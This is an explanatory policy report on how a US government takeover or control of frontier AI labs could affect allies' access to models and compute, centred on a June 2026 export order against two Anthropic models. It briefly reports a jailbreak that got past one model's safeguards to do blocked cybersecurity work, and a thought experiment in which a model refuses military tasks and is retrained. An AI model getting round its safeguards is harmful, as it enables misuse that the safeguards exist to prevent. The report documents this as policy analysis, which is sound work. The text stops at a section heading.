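# Allied and Partner Access to Frontier AI Models and Compute After a US Government Takeover of AI Labs

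## What a takeover could mean and what other countries rely on

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most of them come from a handful of American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments and firms in allied countries mostly use them as they use other American cloud services, over a network and under a commercial contract, on machines they don't control. American companies also own most of the chips that train and run the models. So far, foreign customers have been able to rely on the companies wanting to sell to them. If the US government took control of the companies, its policy would govern each foreign sale, and it is not obvious what that policy would be.

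A takeover here means any arrangement in which the US government, rather than a frontier lab (a company that develops frontier AI models), decides what the lab builds and who may use it. This is broader than nationalization in the ordinary sense. The government could give orders to labs that remain privately owned, acquire shares and board seats, or put its own people in charge of operations. It could also buy or requisition a lab outright, after which a government agency might choose every customer.

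### From oversight to ownership

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay published after a June 2026 order cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, describes state control as escalating in stages. Foreign customers would hardly notice the first stage, which the essay calls visibility, in which labs report on their work, disclose their large computing clusters and submit models for evaluation. The United States began this stage in 2023, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering private industry in the national defense, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results with the government.

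Foreigners begin to feel the effects of a takeover under conditional permission, which gives officials a say over certain releases, who counts as a trusted user, and whether a company may publish a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The people left off a list of trusted users may well be abroad.

Operational integration gives the government a larger role inside the labs. The labs run classified development projects and depend on defense and intelligence contracts, while the government directs part of their capacity and sets priorities for chips and power. At this stage, a partner could lose service even if no one refused it access, because the capacity had gone to other uses.

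In the essay's account, formal nationalization comes last, and only after the earlier stages have failed to satisfy the government or a crisis has struck. Seizing a lab would open disputes over compensation, liability, intellectual property and the Constitution that no one could settle quickly. The essay therefore expects something closer to the defense industry, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in an emergency. That priority would put allies second in an emergency even if the labs stayed in private hands.

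The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington toward a takeover. A model could cross a recognized danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology. Officials could learn too late about a training run or capability jump. The military could come to depend on the models and demand assured access. The fourth is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or "a major offshore compute loophole." The loophole deserves more attention than it gets, since it could be a partner's own data center.

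*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, works through a similar escalation from the company's side, in which the government moves from access to direction to control. It starts from a real dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models. In February 2026 the Department of War threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and then designated the company a supply chain risk. In the thought experiment that follows, the government first obtains an existing model, which falls behind its rivals within a quarter. It then demands the newest model, finds that it refuses some military tasks because of how Anthropic trained it, and compels a retrained version. A few senior researchers leave, teams reorganize, and investors mark the company down. The government ends up guaranteeing the company's debts in exchange for board seats, but by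 the time it has control, the lab is no longer at the frontier.

The scenario assumes one reluctant company facing a government that always gets its way, which jhallard concedes is a simplification. A lab that welcomed government direction might lose far fewer people. The loss of staff still matters for allies because it shows the difference between two harms that are easily confused. A takeover might shut foreigners out of the best models, or it might leave them with full access to a supplier that no longer produces the best models.

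As of December 2026, the United States has much of the first stage in place and has taken second-stage actions more than once, including the June order and a review framework through which it influenced which allies could use new models. Parts of the third stage exist too. Anthropic's Claude runs in classified environments, and The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has engineers embedded in the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service. The essay concluded that the country was not close to formal nationalization but that a soft version was already under way, which still seems about right. In terms of the definition above, Washington has sometimes decided who may use a model but has not taken over decisions about what the labs build.

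### Shares in the labs

Public ownership of AI companies, once a fringe idea, is now under discussion in the White House. On June 5, 2026, President Trump told reporters that the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. The administration had already taken stakes in the chipmaker Intel and in IBM, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism existed for doing the same with the AI companies. In early July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to a US sovereign fund, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all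 AI companies to give the US government*.

Trump returned to the subject in an interview published on October 1. He said he would not nationalize the frontier labs, but when asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump tells TIME the US might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports the exchange and adds that Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in that company. Trump's examples in the interview were financial. He cited the roughly $60 billion he said the government had made on its 10 percent of Intel and the cut it takes from some sales by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

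Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would go further. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, would give the public half of the largest AI companies through a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in the companies' own stock (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). An independent commission would oversee the fund, which Sanders values at nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). That implies the companies are worth about $14 trillion in total, many times OpenAI's $850 billion valuation in June, so the bill must reach well beyond the specialist labs. Quartz (2026) reported that it would require large companies with both AI and other businesses to separate the two.

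These proposals differ in size, but for other countries the control that comes with the shares matters most. A 5 percent holding would not by itself let Washington choose a lab's customers, and would not amount to a takeover. The Sanders bill comes much closer. In a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to take 50% stake in AI companies*, Sanders wrote that voting shares and equal representation on each board would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens." Half the votes would give the government a veto, so it could stop a lab from selling to a foreign ministry, but it could not, on its votes alone, make the lab sell to one. "Our citizens" also refers to Americans, and nothing in the passage obliges the government's directors to consider a user in Canada or Japan.

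Nor does Washington need any shares to restrict a lab. It owned none of Anthropic when the June order took effect.

### What partners hold, and what they only use

A country that depends on American AI depends on several things, and a takeover would affect some of them faster than others.

Hosted access is the most common form of access and the most exposed to a cutoff. The user sends requests over a network and the weights stay on the provider's servers, so the user loses the model entirely when the provider ends service. The service often depends on two companies, the lab that made the model and the cloud company whose machines run it. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become regulators of a kind, and cites reporting that Amazon's cloud division alerted US officials to the security problem behind the June restriction. A foreign customer with a sound contract with the lab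 may therefore still lose service because of a decision by the cloud company or the US government.

A copy of the weights in the partner's own territory is more reliable, because whoever holds the weights and suitable chips can run the model without a connection to the United States. But if the weights are in a data center near Frankfurt that an American company operates, the American company holds them, even though they are in Germany. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, draw this distinction for the AI industry as a whole, separating activities that belong to firms headquartered in a country from activities that take place there under foreign ownership. In their map of the supply chain, Swiss companies are linked to nine positions, while foreign-owned operations in Switzerland account for one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, and foreign-owned operations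 in Vietnam account for four. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control, so having a data center within its borders does not guarantee that a partner government controls the weights stored there.

Partners also rely on access to compute, meaning the specialized chips used to train and run AI models and the data centers that house them. The Commerce Department can require an export license, which is its permission to send a controlled item abroad. Without new chips, a partner cannot expand its data centers or replace worn-out equipment. Installed chips keep working after a cutoff, so partners would feel its effects more slowly than a loss of hosted access. But dependence on chips is harder to escape, because Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute and a single Taiwanese foundry fabricates most of the chips in American AI data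 centers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Finally, other countries rely on updates and the people who make them, a dependence that is easy to overlook while everything works. A model's weights do not wear out, but rivals improve, attackers find new weaknesses, and the engineers who know why the system behaves as it does work for the lab. jhallard stresses this unwritten knowledge, which moves with particular researchers and which even the labs cannot fully write down. The forecast that a government's copy of a model would lose its edge within a quarter also applies to a copy in Paris or Canberra. Classified work would make the engineers' help harder to get, because clearance requirements divide a lab's own staff and would presumably bar many of them from discussing the newest systems with a foreign client.

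A partner with its own copy of the weights, chips and operators could keep using the model for months after a sudden cutoff, perhaps longer for routine work, while a partner with only hosted access could lose the service the same day. Neither could stay at the frontier for long without the lab.

### How much of the world's compute is American

*Geopolitics of AI*, published by the research group Epoch AI on October 27, 2026, estimates mainly from customs records that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries, including America's allies. The concentration is increasing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of newly acquired compute was 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

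Those figures are based on where chips are located, not who owns them, though the ownership figures are similar. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of that compute is in other countries, so an ally's share of the world's compute, excluding machines that an American company could switch off, is likely to be smaller than the location figures suggest.

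Taking over the labs would not automatically give the government this compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI also found that much of the world's AI compute does not serve the top labs. If the government controlled OpenAI and Anthropic but not the cloud companies, it would have the best models but would still rent the chips to run them. To decide who gets chips, it would have to use export licenses or extend its control to the cloud companies. Partners could therefore lose access to the models but keep access to the chips, or lose the chips but keep the models.

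### Narrower access or wider

There are two opposed expectations about what a controlling government would do with all this.

On one view, a takeover would narrow access, because a government that takes charge of a lab for national security reasons will treat its products as security assets, which means secrecy, vetting and putting its own needs first. American chip policy already does some of this. A Commerce Department rule on chip exports to China requires sellers to certify that a sale will not reduce supply for US customers, either by lengthening waits or by using up factory capacity. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, connects the provision with a bipartisan effort in Congress to write an "America First" policy for compute. The rule does not apply to sales to allies, but a shortage would affect them too, and the principle that American buyers go first could easily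 spread. Trump made no exception for allies when he summarized his attitude in his interview with TIME (2026): "we're winning against the world by a lot, and I want to keep winning."

On the other view, state control preserves access or even widens it, because a government gains influence over the countries it supplies. A company sells a model for revenue, but a state can also ask for a military base, a vote or a promise to keep Chinese equipment out of a network, and it may accept a low price to get them. The Cairo Review gives the main reason to think Washington would take this view. If Washington can delay or withdraw American models through a process that outsiders cannot inspect, foreign users have more reason to choose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so each cutoff would help China's developers compete. The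 argument is plausible, but it depends on the Chinese models being good enough. A ministry that needs the best available system to defend its networks may put up with very unpredictable access.

The government's financial interest might also favor continued foreign access. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects to public shareholding because it would tie the public interest to company profits, leading the government to remove regulation and encourage the use of AI whether or not it was appropriate. For customer countries, the same incentive looks like a reason for Washington to keep selling. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of the country's economic output. A government that owned half of those companies would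 be reluctant to lose their foreign customers.

The two expectations may both be correct about different models. An administration could supply last year's model to every ally and keep this year's at home. The number of countries with access would then rise, while the gap between American and allied models, which matters to a defense ministry, grew. The relevant evidence is therefore whether allies fared better than rivals when Washington restricted something, how new the models they received were, and whether they could keep running them without American consent.

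The form of the takeover probably also matters. A government that owns shares in a lab profits when the lab sells abroad. If it instead directs a private lab through security powers, it may get nothing from the sale, and its officials will take the blame if the model ends up in the wrong hands. If this is right, allies have more to fear from control through security powers, which is already under way, than from public ownership, which gets most of the attention.

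## The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models

On Tuesday, June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. That Friday, the US government barred Anthropic from letting foreigners use either version without a license. The order lasted 18 days and is an unusually direct example of what partner countries lose when Washington decides who may use a model.

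### From launch to withdrawal

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. This jailbreak led the model to do some cybersecurity work that the safeguards should have blocked. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that a 24-hour scramble followed.

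The two sides disagree about what happened in those hours. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and turned up only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives both accounts and calls the facts murky.

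Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. It required a license before the company exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, set no end date and did not explain the danger. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

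Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French engineer on a work visa in Boston counted as a foreign person, as did Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks in passing that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but the difficulty of checking nationality is a convincing explanation on its own, since the service had hundreds of millions of users and the deadline was that same evening. Customers lost the newest generation of models but could still use older ones, including Claude Opus 4.8.

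Negotiations started at once. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15, and co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick. Chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction, according to people who described the talks in Fortune (2026).

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 through vetted access, meaning only to organizations that the developer or the government has approved by name. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions could use the model, as could Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5, the public version with stronger safeguards, remained under the original order. Axios' *Commerce Department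 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported from a copy of the letter that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time."

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 no longer needed a license, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on extending access to its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. The government therefore continued to influence which foreigners received Mythos 5 after the legal requirement ended.

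To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks those that look dangerous. It stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company also promised government evaluators earlier access to important new models, faster reports of jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic had found in its own tests that much weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce what Fable 5 did. Lutnick described the outcome differently, writing that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (reported in Bove, 2026).

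The government had restricted users by nationality, but it lifted the restriction after Anthropic changed safeguards that apply to every user, and nothing in the settlement specifically concerned foreigners. This suggests that officials were mainly worried about the model itself and that export law was the quickest tool they had. But Semafor reported that the government was also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

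### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it now needs a license for a stated transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no published rule and no public comment. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says such letters are not new but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented, because it barred every foreign national from models that had faced no export restriction.

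The letter cited two provisions. One, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, allows Commerce to require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the provision to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

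The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had first gone through the interagency and public-notice process in the same section. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and who would decide when to restore access.

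Neither provision settles whether letting someone use a hosted model is an export. If Anthropic sent the weights to a server in London, that would fairly clearly be an export. But hosted access sends no weights abroad, so a control on the weights alone would affect hardly anyone except the company's foreign employees, as Rozenshtein points out.

For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the deemed-export rule. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the release counts as an export to that person's country. Commerce had a choice about whether to apply this rule. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy in government, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export rules because of the effect on American business.

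Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt does not fit the definition because it releases no technology. The user sends and receives text but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to a technology is not a release, since it does not reveal the technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

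That argument concerns foreigners in the United States. To cover a customer in Toronto, Commerce would have to show that remote use from abroad is an export. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, the department said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that legislators thought the department did not already have that power.

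No court made the government defend its reading, so its best arguments have to be reconstructed. One rests on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, access starts to look like a release of the technology. Harvard Law Review replies that the law does not treat object code as source code merely because someone could laboriously recover the source code from it. But distillation is more than a theoretical risk, so the comparison gives Anthropic only limited help. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models this way.

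The government could also argue that some of the answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include an answer that helped someone carry out a cyberattack. This argument avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter named the models without specifying any kind of answer or the controlled items for which the answers would be necessary. To justify cutting off everyone, including people who wanted help with a contract or a spreadsheet, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest, which is the same technical dispute that started the episode.

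Officials have mostly defended the decision as a judgment about risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control office, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on the department's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call." He acknowledged that there was no interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. Asked how the government would get the next lab to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread (S&P Global, 2026).

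Under the statute as written, the critics probably have the better argument, particularly about customers abroad. That should not reassure allied governments much, because a ruling against Commerce would rest on the statute's wording, which the House has already voted to change.

### The Legion lawsuit

The only known court challenge to the order ended without a ruling. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed people in Canada. On June 23, it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to vacate the order and signaling that it would also seek an injunction. The company said it had a contractual right to the model, its Canadian teams had lost access, and the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," according to The Next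 Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Legion also argued that a model and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers. That argument would matter if a future administration tried to cut off foreign users through sanctions law instead of export law.

Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored international access. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process," according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Legion filed 11 days after the order, and the government withdrew the order a week later. The question is still open, and the timing suggests it may stay open for a while, because a cutoff of a few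 weeks can seriously damage a business and still end before a judge rules on it.

Anthropic, which had the most at stake, did not sue. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $900 billion and needed the models back quickly. HSF Kramer concludes that negotiation may work better than litigation for companies in this position. That is probably true for the companies, but foreign customers had no place in those negotiations.

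### How allies and customers responded

Britain had reason to expect better treatment than most countries, but helping to test the models gave it no right to keep using them. Its AI Security Institute was one of only a handful of organizations that tested both models before release, a minister told the House of Lords on June 16 (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In the Lords, the minister said only that Britain was in touch with the US government and would not discuss American export decisions.

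In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the order ended the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The European Commission responded that such measures must "not be discriminatory," The Decoder reported. Much of the allies' difficulty was that the order favored Americans but treated all foreigners alike, so a hospital in Belgium needed the same license as a user in Russia.

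Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was calmer than most. He told reporters before the G7 summit in France that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be doing something wrong if they failed to diversify (Grenada Chronicle). Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe was blunter, comparing AI to electricity and warning that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. In Britain, Al Carns, a member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

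Many of these reactions treated the order as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" and was willing to use it on Europe. Christakis rejects that reading in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order may have been a legitimate response to a security problem, or a misguided one, but was not a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. The evidence about motive mostly supports Christakis. Americans lost the models too, Washington is not known to have asked allied governments for anything in return, and the order ended when Anthropic changed its safeguards.

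The way access was restored is harder to reconcile with the idea that allies were merely caught up in someone else's dispute. Chatham House notes that every organization on the June 26 list was American. A Canadian working for a listed American company could use Mythos 5, but the Canadian government's cyber defenders could not. By then the government and Anthropic had a working method for approving organizations one at a time, so they could have added a few allied agencies, but Washington chose not to, at least for those last four days.

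The research firm Gartner said that no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and warned that it would probably happen again (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics research center, expected customers to see the same risk in future models from OpenAI and Google (Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026).

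It took companies some effort to work out whether the order affected them, because they could be using Fable 5 through another company's product without having signed anything with Anthropic. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig to its clients, told companies to look for sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that might be calling the models in the background. The order also covered companies' foreign staff in the United States.

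It is less clear whether customers will leave. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at Commerce, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict American controls push buyers toward other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own products. Reinsch cites night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption, among other examples. The alternatives may be worse than the American product, but buyers prefer them to nothing. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese open-weight models would make an attractive backup for some uses, but that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centers or chips to make the administration reconsider. Eighteen days was too short to show which effect is stronger, especially with the previous Claude models still running.

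### The comparison with Snowden

In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Cameron Kerry (2026) compares the June 2026 order with Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of documents about American surveillance. Kerry was acting secretary of commerce at the time of the leak. One leaked slide showed the logos of American internet companies beside a description of PRISM, a National Security Agency program for collecting international email traffic. Press reports wrongly said that the agency was tapping directly into the companies' servers. President Obama then reassured Americans that the program did not apply to US citizens. This implied that it might apply to everyone else.

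European customers began looking for other suppliers, and Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, called for a European internet. Kerry recalls having to push the White House to consider the commercial damage, because the discussion had been entirely about national security. The administration eventually declassified a lot of material and issued new safeguards for foreigners in 2014. Distrust persisted, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry thinks the Anthropic order repeats the mistake because it "brands allies as adversaries" and leads them to do the same.

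The parallel is strongest on that last point. In both cases Washington treated Americans and foreigners differently, and it counted allies as foreigners. But surveillance didn't interrupt service. A German company that distrusted its American email provider in 2013 could keep using it while looking for another, whereas in June 2026 foreign customers lost access to the models. The remedies also differ. Publishing the rules can reassure people who fear secret monitoring, but a customer who knows the rules for cutting off a model can still lose access to it.

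Europe's response to the Snowden disclosures also counts against predictions that allies will now abandon American AI. European distrust lasted for more than a decade, but the EU still relies on suppliers outside the bloc for about 70 percent of its cloud computing, according to official figures cited by Nolan.

### If the government had owned the lab

If the US government had owned Anthropic in June, it would not have needed Lutnick's letter, because an owner can decide whom to serve. Commerce had to describe the use of a model as an export because it was ordering a private company to stop doing something otherwise lawful. Under government ownership, the arguments about deemed exports, distillation and object code would lose most of their importance, since the export rules limit what the government may forbid a company to sell but do not require a government-owned lab to sell anything. A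 company in Legion's position would probably have to rely on its contract instead.

Foreign customers might also know much less about what had happened. "Is informed" letters are confidential, and this one became public because Anthropic announced it the same evening, with its objections, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter four days later. A government-owned lab could not hide a worldwide shutdown, but it could quietly withdraw a model from three foreign ministries, or give them a weaker version, and no independent company would have a reason to disclose it. Congress could still ask questions, as it did in June, but only if members knew that something had happened.

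After a takeover, there would also be no company to bargain with the government. Anthropic was losing sales every day, and its staff could show officials what the jailbreak did and build a fix. Its interests overlapped with those of foreign customers, even though it did not represent them. If the lab were state-owned, someone else would have to argue for foreign users against the security agencies. The State Department might do it, but it had no required role in the June decision and would not automatically get one under public ownership.

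Government ownership might have prevented the episode or made it milder. The administration and Anthropic were already fighting over military use of the models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the cutoff. A government would not have that dispute with a lab it owned. Its evaluators could have found the weakness before June 9, and the lab could have fixed it without interrupting customers' access. The government would also have borne the lost revenue directly. But earlier testing could just as easily have led officials to withhold Fable 5 from foreign users from the start. Allied users would then have gone without it for more than 18 days, and might never have known what it could do.

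Whether labs can check users' nationality may matter more than who owns the labs. In June, Anthropic could not tell allied users apart from Americans, so American companies lost the models too. That helped allied users, because the protests came from people whom Washington had to take seriously, including Legion and the House members who wrote to Lutnick. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, some of them at American firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the curbs. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If labs can check nationality reliably, the government could cut off foreigners next time without cutting off Americans. A government that owned the lab could order those checks in advance.

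## How Washington chose which allies could use new models in 2026

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, a much milder order about the same kind of model. It invited AI developers to let the government examine their strongest models before other outsiders could use them. Participation was voluntary, and the order did not mention allies. But over the next four months, the review that grew out of it affected when allied governments got new American models, and for a few weeks Washington denied Britain's official testers access to them.

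### The order and the August framework

Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model," using classified tests of its hacking ability. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," and may work with officials to choose those partners. None of this may be read as authorizing a mandatory license.

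Under the order, the 30 days come before even the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often treat them as a period before public release. A foreign agency could at best be one of those partners, so it would always get access after the US government. It might not qualify at all, because the partners are supposed to help secure critical infrastructure, and the users that other parts of the order are meant to help are American, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

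The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares covered models to the sensors and lasers that fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The comparison fits the technology, but Wassenaar's members draw up its control lists together, whereas American officials alone decide which models the review covers.

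Agencies had until August 1 to turn the order into a working framework. On August 4, officials reviewed the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, so most of the industry did not know which models it covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Chris McGuire, a former official, called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

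The review applies only to closed models, which their developers tightly control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). It therefore should not affect allies that run open-weight models, but it could affect those that want the best American models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell closed ones.

The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not determine, including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Allied officials presumably wanted that answer more than any other, but four months after the order they had no public text to consult.

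### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed how the review might work before the framework existed. In late June, the White House asked the company to limit the model to a few government-approved partners. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both considered it "on par" with Anthropic's Mythos (Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). OpenAI agreed to the request, and on June 26 it opened a preview of the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, to selected customers. It said it hoped to release Sol and two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, within weeks.

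Accounts of the government's part in choosing those customers differ slightly. OpenAI wrote that the preview was for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government," which could mean that it only told officials who they were. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first, and AP (2026) called the release part of "an unprecedented government vetting" of AI products. In either case, officials saw the customers' names before the model was released to them, and OpenAI was unlikely to keep a customer they disliked.

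Chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day. Customers who were not on the list had waited 13 days, whether they were in the United States or abroad.

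The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just watched the government take Anthropic's models off the market. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, is probably right that the June order made refusal look dangerous. But fear probably wasn't OpenAI's only reason, since a source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models were shut down.

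David Sacks made the sharpest complaint from Trump's own side. He pointed out that Trump had promised a year earlier to win the AI race by being pro-innovation, and warned that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril," as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The dispute was about American competitiveness, but foreign customers would probably get new models sooner if Sacks's side prevailed, whether or not anyone in Washington had considered them.

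### Who approved the lists

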